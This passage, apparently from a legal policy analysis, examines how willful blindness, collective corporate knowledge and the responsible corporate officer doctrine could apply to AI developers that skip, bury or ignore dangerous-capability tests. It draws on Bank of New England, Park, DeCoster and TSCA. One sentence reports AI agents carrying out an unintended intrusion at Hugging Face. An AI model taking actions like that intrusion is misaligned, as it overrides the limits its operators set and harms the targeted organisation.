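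In the July 2025 draft of SB 53, California legislators replaced "willful or reckless" with "knowing". A company could have argued, much as Graber did, that they had deliberately limited the higher fines to actual knowledge. But Alito treated willful blindness as worse than recklessness, so removing recklessness doesn't show that legislators wanted to excuse a company that canceled a test to avoid the result.

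A court would therefore probably count willful blindness as knowledge, but this is less certain under state laws than federal ones, because state courts interpret their own statutes and don't have to follow *Global-Tech*. A court that preferred the Model Penal Code's definition could find that Company D had knowledge if its managers believed the capability was highly probable, without finding that they deliberately avoided confirming it. A court that agreed with Kennedy would require actual knowledge from both Company C and Company D. Legislators can settle the question by defining knowledge in the statute, as Congress did in the False Claims Act, which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

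## What a company knows when no single employee knows it

Willful blindness requires that a person believed the danger was highly probable. In a large AI company, the facts that would lead someone to that belief may be spread across teams that never compare them. An enforcer would then have to argue that the company knew the sum of what its employees knew, even though none of them knew all of it. Lawyers call this theory collective knowledge, and American courts disagree about it.

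### When an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing whatever an employee learns on the job. The Supreme Court applied this rule to criminal cases in 1909, holding that prosecutors could charge a railroad with "the knowledge and purposes" of its agents, as Elliott recounts in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. An agent here is a person authorized to act for the company, not AI software.

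The employee doesn't have to be an executive. But as Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also show that at least one employee met every element of the offense, including the required state of mind. In their example, Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, while Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has knowingly lied, so the company may not have committed a crime.

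In 2003 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to require that the employee who signs a certificate be the one who knows it is false. It warned that companies would otherwise set up "segregated 'certifying' offices" whose staff did nothing but sign certificates. An AI company therefore probably couldn't avoid a penalty by leaving the release decision to an uninformed manager, if a researcher knew both that the model was dangerous and that the company was releasing it unblocked. The case is harder when no employee knows both facts.

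### The Bank of New England's missing reports

In the 1980s, American banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer of the Bank of New England, made 31 withdrawals that the bank should have reported. Each time, he handed a teller two to four checks for less than $10,000 each and received a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

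To convict the bank, prosecutors had to prove that it acted willfully, meaning that it knew about the reporting rule and intended to break it. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the rule if any employee had learned it on the job. The judge said the bank also knew the rule if several employees each knew part of it and together knew all of it, because the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know".

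The judge also told the jury it could find that the bank had acted willfully if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether the bank was indifferent, jurors could consider how it had taught employees the law, checked that they followed it, and responded to warnings.

The jury convicted only the bank, on 31 counts, and acquitted McDonough and the two former head tellers on trial with him. Hersh's *Silent Partners*, a reader's letter to the Los Angeles Times, gives the fine as $1.24 million, or $40,000 per count against a maximum of $500,000. The bank also paid a civil penalty of $31,000, or $1,000 for each missing report, according to Zagaris's *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act* (1988).

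On appeal, the bank argued that the jury could have convicted it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the verdict and called the collective-knowledge instruction "not only proper but necessary". The court reasoned that large companies divide information among their employees and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had combined it.

### Was the bank guilty of indifference?

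The appeals court had enough evidence to uphold the verdict without combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, one of the head tellers, knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Every branch manager and head teller had been instructed in a 1983 memo to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was splitting his checks to avoid the reports. In August 1984 the branch learned that the withdrawals were under investigation and reportable. It did not report the last one, although it still had about a week to do so on time.

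Indifference explains the verdict better than Murphy's own guilt does. Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the court seemingly relied on Murphy's guilt, which would make this an ordinary case of attributing one employee's state of mind to a company. But the jury had acquitted Murphy, and the testimony about "a good customer" concerned a single occasion, while the bank's conviction covered 31. The First Circuit wrote that the jury could have found flagrant indifference because employees had so many reasons for suspicion and failed even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

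The knowledge the jury could pool was also fairly limited. According to the court's opinion, McDonough gave all his checks to one teller each time, so that teller saw the whole withdrawal. Elliott instead describes him using a different teller for each transaction, so that nobody saw the total. The judge allowed the jury to combine employees' knowledge of parts of the reporting rule, which any bank should know. Combining facts about a product that separate teams discovered is a bigger step, although the First Circuit's reasoning was broad enough to allow it.

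Elliott says most scholars nevertheless read the decision as letting courts pool employees' knowledge without limit. Two lawyers, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, argued in 1997 that the court had implicitly required willful blindness too. Elliott finds this contradictory, because a company that has all the facts can't also be avoiding them. He would instead ask whether the company's procedures enabled it to gather and act on the information the law required. Suppose an employee of a tax firm knows that a client's figures are false but is out sick when a colleague files the return. Elliott would not pool their knowledge if the firm's procedures normally caught such errors.

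### Innocent fragments in a nuclear contract

The D.C. Circuit rejected pooling in a civil case, *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). Science Applications advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials and promised to avoid conflicts of interest. It also worked for two companies on a project that involved recycling such materials, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a recycling trade association. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for public money.

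The trial judge told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found that the company had knowingly submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements, and the judge ordered the company to pay about $6.5 million.

The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the verdict and ordered a new trial. It pointed out that the instruction allowed the jury to find that the company knew about the conflicts even if no employee had been aware of both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this "negligence or mistake by another name" and objected that the pool included the knowledge of potentially thousands of ordinary employees.

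The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Bank of New England* because proof of intent in that case had depended on particular employees, and because the False Claims Act already defines "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure keeps it from learning that its claims are false, the government can use that as evidence of either. Science Applications could therefore still lose the new trial. The court thought a jury could find that some employees knew about the conflicts, or that the company's systems were reckless.

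Many AI laws may not define "knowing" this way. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, for example, used the word for its higher fines without mentioning recklessness. An enforcer could argue that such a law requires pooling employees' knowledge, because nothing else covers a company that divides up its information. The developer would reply that legislators who left out recklessness can't have meant to punish poor communication as knowledge. That reply is convincing if teams failed to talk by accident. If executives deliberately kept them apart, the enforcer may not need pooling, because it can try to prove that the executives were willfully blind.

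In 2010 Massachusetts's highest court refused to let prosecutors combine "the knowledge and conduct of multiple employees", according to Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011). The next year a lower appeals court distinguished that ruling. It allowed pooling of employees' knowledge for offenses that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness, as Nyquist and colleagues report. That distinction would allow pooling for a "knowing" AI violation.

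### The Pacific Gas and Electric prosecution

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing 8 people and injuring 58. Federal prosecutors charged the company with obstructing the investigation and with 27 violations of pipeline safety law, such as failing to keep accurate records and to identify threats to its pipelines. They had to prove that the safety violations were knowing and willful.

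The prosecutor told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider the actions of all PG&E's employees together. Courthouse News reported that PG&E's lawyer objected that collective knowledge couldn't show specific intent. In December 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the charges, ruling that the grand jury could ask whether employees had collectively known about a legal duty and disregarded it. The judge noted that the prosecutor hadn't asked the grand jury to add up "innocent pieces of information". The ruling was a weak endorsement of pooling employees' knowledge, because courts dismiss charges over grand jury errors only if the errors prejudiced the defendant.

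A jury convicted PG&E in August 2016 of five safety violations and of obstruction. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that prosecutors had relied on collective knowledge without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, described the verdict in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* as the first in decades to rest on collective intent. Solow wrote that the judge let jurors pool employees' knowledge and infer willfulness from the company's legal duty.

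Nyquist and colleagues disagree with Solow about willfulness. They cite a written order of July 2016, under which the jury could find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. They are probably right about this, because they identify the exact instruction. Solow may still be right that jurors could pool knowledge. If so, the jury could combine what different employees knew, but could convict only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

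The judge in the PG&E case relied on older rulings, mostly about trucking companies. According to Nyquist and colleagues, those companies had a specific regulatory duty, courts accepted indifference as willfulness, and the facts suggested that the companies had deliberately disregarded the duty. In a 1974 case, employees collectively knew of safety violations, and the company did nothing. An AI developer that ignored a legal duty to test its models, or to follow its own safety framework, would be in a similar position.

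Federal prosecutors may use collective knowledge less in future. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead of "collective knowledge theories". In December he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche made similar comments about corporate prosecutions. But Galeotti acknowledged there could be exceptions, and the policy doesn't bind California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53.

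### Three teams and one release

Suppose Company F is subject to the same imagined law as Companies C, D and E, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or $10 million for a knowing violation. Its biology team finds that the model substantially helps novices make a pathogen, but assumes the safeguards will block this help. The safeguards team knows that users can easily get around the safeguards, but assumes the model isn't capable enough in biology for this to matter. A release manager receives a form with the boxes "biology tests complete" and "safeguards installed" both checked, and approves the release.

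Under the ordinary rule, Company F didn't know it was breaking the law, because no employee knew both facts. The broad reading of *Bank of New England* gives the opposite result, because the two teams knew both facts between them. Under the other approaches, the result depends on why nobody put the facts together.

| Approach | What would make the violation "knowing" | Maximum fine for Company F |
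|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | One employee knew both facts | $1m |
| *Bank of New England*, broad reading | Employees knew both facts between them | $10m |
| *Bank of New England*, indifference reading | Employees knew both facts between them, and the company was flagrantly indifferent to its duty | $1m, or $10m if it ignored warnings about the form |
| *Science Applications* | An employee knew both facts, or someone deliberately kept them apart | $1m, or $10m if managers told the teams not to talk |
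| Elliott's proposal | The company had both facts, but its procedures couldn't bring them together | Probably $10m |

Elliott's proposal counts against Company F because the form has no room for either result. If the form had included a space for each, and an employee had carelessly left one out, the company would probably face only the lower fine. Under *Science Applications*, the poor form might be enough for the higher fine if the AI law defined knowledge to include recklessness. That would depend on whether anyone had realized how little the manager could learn from the form.

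The PG&E instruction, as Nyquist and colleagues describe it, would matter only if the higher fine required a willful violation. The enforcer would then need to find an employee who had willfully broken the law, and nobody at Company F did.

A single email could change most of these answers. If the safeguards team had sent its findings to the head of the biology team, who knew the release was going ahead, one person would have known both facts, and Company F would face the $10 million maximum even under the ordinary rule.

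### Why pooling can encourage communication but discourage tests

Under the ordinary rule, Company F saves money if nobody sends that email. With a 50% chance of punishment, its expected fine is at most $0.5 million if no employee has both facts. If one employee has both, the company can spend $1 million on a fix or face an expected fine of $5 million. Pooling removes the advantage of keeping the teams apart, because the expected fine for an unfixed problem is then $5 million either way, and the company would be better off finding the problem in time to fix it.

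However, pooling also makes testing more expensive if the result might get lost. In the original example, the test found the dangerous capability in 16% of models. Suppose the company fixes a model for $1 million if the result reaches the release manager. Otherwise, the company releases the model unfixed, and no employee knows both facts. The table shows the average cost across all models, excluding the price of the test and the models it misses.

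| Rule | Half of bad results reach the manager | 90% reach the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $0.12m | $0.152m |
| Pooling | $0.48m | $0.224m |

For example, when half the results get through, the cost under pooling is 0.16 × (0.5 × $1 million + 0.5 × $5 million) = $0.48 million. Raising that share to 90% saves the company $0.256 million under pooling but costs it $0.032 million under the ordinary rule.

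If the company never ran the test, its expected fines for the same models would be only $0.08 million under either rule, because it would have no result to pool. Pooling therefore gives companies that test a good reason to share their results, but it also increases how much a company saves in expected fines by not testing. The effect is smallest for a company whose results nearly always reach the right person.

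Additional tests could also give an enforcer more scattered evidence to combine later. After an attack, an investigator who knows what went wrong might find one worrying score, one complaint about safeguards and one remark in a meeting, and conclude that the company knew, even if nobody there had reason to connect them. This risk is the best argument for the D.C. Circuit's approach. A duty to test, such as the European one, would make pooling employees' knowledge less risky, because a company that skipped tests to avoid creating such evidence could be fined for skipping them.

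### When only an AI has seen the result

Suppose Company G uses an AI evaluator to test an unreleased model overnight by running and grading 10,000 conversations about biology. In 40 of them, the model guides a simulated novice through making a pathogen. The evaluator records each one in a log and sends the staff a summary with a pass rate of 99.6%. Nobody opens the log, and the company releases the model.

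The courts in these cases considered what people knew, so they didn't have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has recorded. Under the ordinary rule the company probably doesn't, because software isn't an employee or a legal agent. Even the broad instruction in *Bank of New England* covered only what employees knew.

The Supreme Court's 1964 defamation decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* also supports Company G. The newspaper had published an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking stories in its own files. As Solow notes, the Court held that having those stories on file didn't prove that the Times "knew" the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to show what the people responsible for publishing it had in mind. An enforcer could reply that the Court made defamation hard to prove to protect free speech, which isn't a reason to protect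 a company that ignores its own safety tests.

How the information reached the staff would probably matter too. The memo in *Bank of New England* was good evidence of knowledge because the bank had sent it to the people responsible for filing reports. An automatic alert in the release manager's inbox would be similar, especially if the manager had opened it, while an unread log on a server is more like the newspaper's files.

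Company G's staff saw the summary, so they could have worked out that the model had failed 40 times. If they believed some of those failures very probably involved real help with a pathogen, and they deliberately didn't open the log, a court could find them willfully blind. If they assumed the evaluator had made grading mistakes, they were probably careless or reckless.

Elliott doesn't discuss AI evaluators, but his proposal fits this case better than the existing rules do. He points out that any information system has to discard some information. A thermostat, for example, reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". Nobody can read 10,000 conversations every morning, so Company G needed a summary. But a pass rate is a poor summary of a test for weapons dangers, where even one detailed success may matter. The company had the information it needed and designed a procedure that hid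 it from the decision-makers. A court that adopted Elliott's proposal could treat that as knowledge, though the proposal is so far only a law student's suggestion.

Employees may also learn only later what their company's AI agents have done. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI calls its models' actions unintended and describes how it detected and investigated them.

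If courts treated developers as knowing everything in their unread logs, developers could reduce their liability by recording less or deleting logs sooner, which would make dangerous behavior harder to investigate. But a developer could automate its tests and make sure nobody saw the worst results if unread logs never counted. A constructive-knowledge rule would avoid part of this problem at Company G, because the enforcer would only have to show that a careful developer would have read the 40 conversations the company's evaluator had flagged.

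## Officers convicted without proof of knowledge in Dotterweich and Park

For some food and drug crimes in the United States, prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge, so they don't need to rely on willful blindness or collective knowledge. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, if a company sells contaminated food or a mislabeled drug, a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent the violation, even if the executive knew nothing about it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in Dotterweich, which involved a drug wholesaler, and Park, which involved a supermarket chain.

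### The president of Buffalo Pharmacal

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, which the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibits. The jury couldn't reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts. The judge fined him $500 on each and put him on probation for 60 days. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought the Act normally punished only the company.

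In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction by 5 votes to 4. Justice Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in an unlawful shipment was guilty, whether or not they knew they were doing wrong. He acknowledged that the law might be hard on some of them, but said Congress had preferred to place the risk on people who had "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on helpless customers. That reasoning also fits an AI developer that skips a test, since the developer, unlike the public, could have found out about the danger.

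Frankfurter declined to define who had a responsible share and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew of the shipments. He thought Congress had to be much clearer before a court could convict someone based on a job title.

The Act did protect dealers from prosecution if they received drugs in good faith and had a signed guarantee from the supplier that the drugs complied with the Act. A dealer who asked no questions did not have this protection.

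### Rodents in Acme's warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

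Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the second letter he had consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would correct the problem. Park didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he admitted receiving the 1970 letter and said that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities. He also conceded that his system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 per count.

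An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury hadn't been required to find any "wrongful action" by Park himself. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction 6–3. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act gives responsible officers "a positive duty to seek out and remedy violations when they occur" and, above all, a duty to set up measures that prevent violations. He acknowledged that these duties were demanding, but thought the public could expect them of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

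Under this rule, prosecutors must show that the officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and failed to do so. Officers can defend themselves by offering evidence that they were "powerless" to do either. Prosecutors then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officers had that power. Burger wrote that even if a president couldn't control daily conditions in 874 stores, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

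The chief executive of Company E would have a good claim to this defense because the company's model helped novices in a way no expert had thought of, but the head of Company D would not, because that company never ran the biology test its rivals ran.

Justice Stewart read Burger's standard as negligence and agreed with it. He dissented because the trial judge had told jurors to convict Park if he had a "responsible relation to the situation". Stewart thought this was little more than telling them to find Park guilty if he was guilty.

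### Salmonella at Quality Egg

Prosecutors have since used the doctrine to send executives to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, some tests of the company's hens and barns found salmonella, and positive results became more frequent through 2010. But before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that had bought them, and that sample tested negative. In 2010, contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill, by an official estimate, and investigators traced the outbreak to Quality Egg.

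The DeCosters were in much the same position as Company C, which canceled its follow-up after an alarming short test. In their plea agreements they said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated, and the government conceded it had found nobody at the company who knew. Under a law that required knowledge, prosecutors would have had to argue willful blindness. The DeCosters could have answered that they had hired experts to get rid of the salmonella and that their one egg test had found none. But they pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible corporate officers, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

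In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison sentences by 2 votes to 1, and each judge took a different view of the doctrine. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees did. She relied on the trial judge's finding that they "knew or should have known" that the eggs needed more testing. Judge Gruender thought *Park* required negligence, and agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Beam, dissenting, argued that the Constitution forbids prison without a guilty mind. He also noted that no regulation had required the company to test its eggs until July 2010.

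Beam's point about the regulation shows how the doctrine can encourage testing even when no law requires it. The Act prohibited selling contaminated eggs, and the DeCosters couldn't reliably comply without finding out which eggs were contaminated. Quality Egg also stated in its food safety plan that it tested its flocks for salmonella, but it never did.

### Barring Purdue's executives from health programs

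An officer who avoids prison can still lose more than a fine. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing the opioid painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other pain medications. Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. They had to admit that they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the false claims, but not that they knew about them. The judge gave each a $5,000 fine, three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and ordered them to give up about $34.5 million in pay between them.

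The Department of Health and Human Services then barred them from federal health programs for 20 years, later reduced to 12. Medicare and similar programs won't pay for anything a barred person supplies, so in effect that person can't work for a company that sells to those programs.

In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the department could bar the executives because their convictions were factually related to fraud. The executives had asked for a shorter ban, arguing that their lack of awareness was a "mental condition" that reduced their blame, but the court said the rule they cited covered illness and disability. It also saw no serious due process problem, because the government may refuse to deal with executives who could have prevented a fraud against it. However, the court told the department to reconsider the 12-year ban, because the normal ban for such a misdemeanor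 was three years and the department had relied on earlier cases with more serious convictions.

A long ban probably deters a well-paid executive more than a $5,000 fine does. A similar penalty could affect the leaders of AI companies that sell to governments.

### What an officer gains by ordering a test

As in the original cost comparison, suppose a model has a 20% chance of having the dangerous capability and a test finds it 80% of the time. The authorities convict the chief executive in half of the cases where they could prove guilt. The table shows the executive's chance of conviction under a law that requires knowledge and under a strict version of the *Park* rule, leaving aside any defense that the executive was powerless to prevent the violation.

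| The executive's decision | Knowledge required | *Park* rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order no test | 0% | 10% |
| Order a test and fix what it finds | 0% | 2% |
| Order a test and release the model regardless | 8% | 10% |

If the law requires knowledge, a test can never reduce the executive's risk of conviction, and it creates a risk if the company might release the model despite a bad result. Under the *Park* rule, testing and fixing the model cuts the chance of conviction from 10% to 2%. The remaining 2% comes from dangers the test misses. An executive who ordered a careful test might avoid conviction in those cases too, by showing that nobody could have prevented the violation.

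The company pays for the test and the fix, so this protection costs the executive little. It could lead an executive to approve a test even when it costs the company more than it saves in fines. The protection may not be enough if the executive's bonus or share value depends on an early release.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) describes this effect from experience. He cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that a safety checklist gives executives things to test, while personal liability makes them worry about what the list leaves out. He also made sure that problems reached him early. This is one founder's account of his own conduct, but it matches the reasoning in *Park*.

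Knowledge still matters somewhat under the doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the 1970 letter against Park because it undermined his claim that he could rely on his subordinates. The judge who sentenced the DeCosters held the positive salmonella tests against them. If they had never tested their barns, they could still have been convicted but might have received a lighter sentence. The judge also had other reasons to send them to prison, including their "egregious" sanitation and their employees' bribery of an inspector.

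The Act's penalties also depend on state of mind. When Park was convicted, the maximum prison term was one year for an ordinary first violation and three years for one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. An officer could therefore reduce the possible sentence by staying ignorant, but could not avoid conviction that way.

### Which offenses the doctrine covers

Burger applied the rule to a statute that did not require "consciousness of wrongdoing". If legislators made it a crime to *knowingly* release a dangerous model, an executive who never ordered a test could still claim ignorance. Legislators can also add a requirement of knowledge or other fault later. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the food and drug law to willful or grossly negligent violations, but House and Senate negotiators removed the change.

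The *Park* rule also requires a violation for the officer to prevent. Company B complied with SB 53 despite its cheap biology test, so its chief executive would not be guilty even if California adopted that rule.

### Prison without a guilty mind

Business groups accept small fines under the doctrine more readily than prison. In *United States v. DeCoster*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued to the Eighth Circuit that due process forbids imprisoning anyone for a strict liability offense. The court answered that Congress can punish people without proof of a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction doesn't gravely damage their reputation. It considered even the one-year maximum sentence small enough, and cited a 1943 case in which another appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for the president of a company that had shipped bad eggs.

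The ruling supports prison without fault less than its result suggests. Two of the three judges, Gruender and Beam, thought that imprisoning officers solely for their subordinates' violations would raise serious due process concerns. A law that required negligence would largely avoid this problem and still reach an executive who carelessly skipped a standard test. A long sentence would be harder to defend. The Eighth Circuit contrasted the DeCosters' case with one in which another court had found a felony with a two-year maximum sentence too severe a penalty.

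### Careful officers and defensive paperwork

The doctrine could also discourage the people a company most needs. A post on food-safety lawyer Bill Marler's blog is titled *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?* Someone who takes the risk of prosecution seriously may turn down the job, which then goes to someone who worries less. Food companies have continued to find chief executives since 1943, but that doesn't show how careful those executives are. The risk may be greater in AI, where even a careful test can miss a dangerous capability. The defense of being powerless should help, but a cautious candidate may not want to depend on a jury accepting it.

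Executives who take the job may try to protect themselves with paperwork, by commissioning a weak test, having several committees approve the result, and keeping the signed forms in case of a prosecution. Written plans didn't protect the DeCosters. Quality Egg had plans for preventing salmonella, but an expert for the government found almost no records that anyone had carried them out, and inspectors saw manure piled to the rafters of one building. The flaws in a poor AI test would be less obvious, so prosecutors would need specialists to explain them to a jury.

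Because the doctrine depends on authority, an executive could also try to avoid liability by handing the release decision to a junior employee. Delegating didn't protect Park, because he was responsible for the system of delegation and could have changed it.

### What directors must oversee in Delaware

Directors of Delaware corporations have a weaker duty to find out about risks. The leading recent case, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had failed to oversee food safety.

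According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about when managers had to report problems. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had heard nothing important about them. A lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's monitoring had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no effort to monitor it. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the directors were liable.

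The directors' ignorance was part of the case against them, as Park's failure to prevent the problem was in his. But the stockholder had to allege bad faith, which the court described as an "utter failure to attempt" to set up a reasonable reporting system. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, explains that a plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The directors don't have to have known about the contamination itself. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the law firm Jones Day warns that such claims remain among the hardest to win in corporate law.

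Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central a risk for a frontier AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker, so a board that never asked about them could face a similar suit. It could probably avoid one by creating a safety committee and reading regular reports, even if the tests behind those reports were mediocre. The duty encourages directors to make sure results reach them, which would help at Company F, where two teams never compared their findings. But it encourages good tests less than the *Park* rule does. Directors owe this duty to the company and its stockholders, so any damages would go to the company rather than to the victims of an attack.

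### AI laws and bills up to December 2026

No American law on frontier AI developers appears to make officers personally liable as *Park* did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 and the EU's Article 101 fine developers, not their officers. Tsetis wrote in October 2026 that nothing yet held the leaders of AI companies personally accountable. In late September, leaders of several of the largest companies had signed a White House accord promising independent audits and board oversight of safety, but it was voluntary.

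Congress was considering broader liability. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer's criminal liability doesn't automatically extend to its chief executive, but prosecutors could more easily argue for applying the *Park* rule to the executive if the offense didn't require knowledge.

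The harshest proposal for individuals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A person who attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. A company could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

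This penalty could apply to an executive who ordered prohibited work, but it would be a poor basis for convicting one who merely failed to look for such work. An attempt conviction normally requires intent, and a 20-year sentence is far longer than the penalties the Eighth Circuit described as relatively small.

Ramakrishnan has also proposed liability for officers. Tsetis wants consequences for AI leaders who underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings, or release systems they know pose serious risks, but doesn't specify whether those consequences should be civil or criminal. Liability for underfunding safety could reach an executive who never ordered tests, although a court would have to decide how much funding was enough.

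## Toxic chemicals and the duty to report only known risks

To comply reliably with food law, the DeCosters had to find out whether their eggs were contaminated. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) required American chemical makers to report serious dangers they had found, but for the law's first 40 years, most of them didn't have to look for any unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered tests, which it seldom managed to do.

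### How the reporting and testing rules worked

Section 8(e) of the Act requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. In a memo on a case against the chemical company DuPont, EPA (2013) explains that this duty lasts until the company reports the information or actually knows that EPA has it from someone else.

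Section 8(e) is stricter than a penalty for "knowing" violations in that a company can't avoid the duty to report by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from a study. But a company that has never studied its chemical has nothing to report.

Congress declared in the Act that "adequate data should be developed" on chemicals and that manufacturers and processors should be responsible for doing so. Under section 4, EPA could order tests, but until 2016 it first had to show that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in substantial amounts. In *Toxic Ignorance*, a report for the Environmental Defense Fund, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) called this a Catch-22, because EPA needed data to show that it needed data. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent one testing rule back to EPA because the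 agency had too little evidence that people were exposed to the chemical.

In 20 years under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA took testing actions on 263 of the roughly 75,000 chemicals on its inventory. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical but didn't have to test it first, and more than half of the notices contained no toxicity data. In 2005 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Act generally left EPA with the slow and expensive work of obtaining data on existing chemicals.

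Sections 4 and 8(e) together gave companies a reason not to test. If a company found a hazard and reported it, EPA had the evidence it needed to order more tests or restrict the chemical.

### Counting the missing data

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, surveyed the results in 1984. Its committees drew a random sample of 675 substances from lists of drugs, pesticides, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and other chemicals, then chose 100 with at least some basic toxicity data to examine in detail (*Summary and Conclusions*). They compared each study with a standard test protocol and judged whether the data were good enough to assess the danger to human health (*Data Evaluation*).

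| Type of substance | Enough data for a complete health assessment | No toxicity data found |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 18% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 10% | 38% |
| Food additives | 5% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 2% | 56% |
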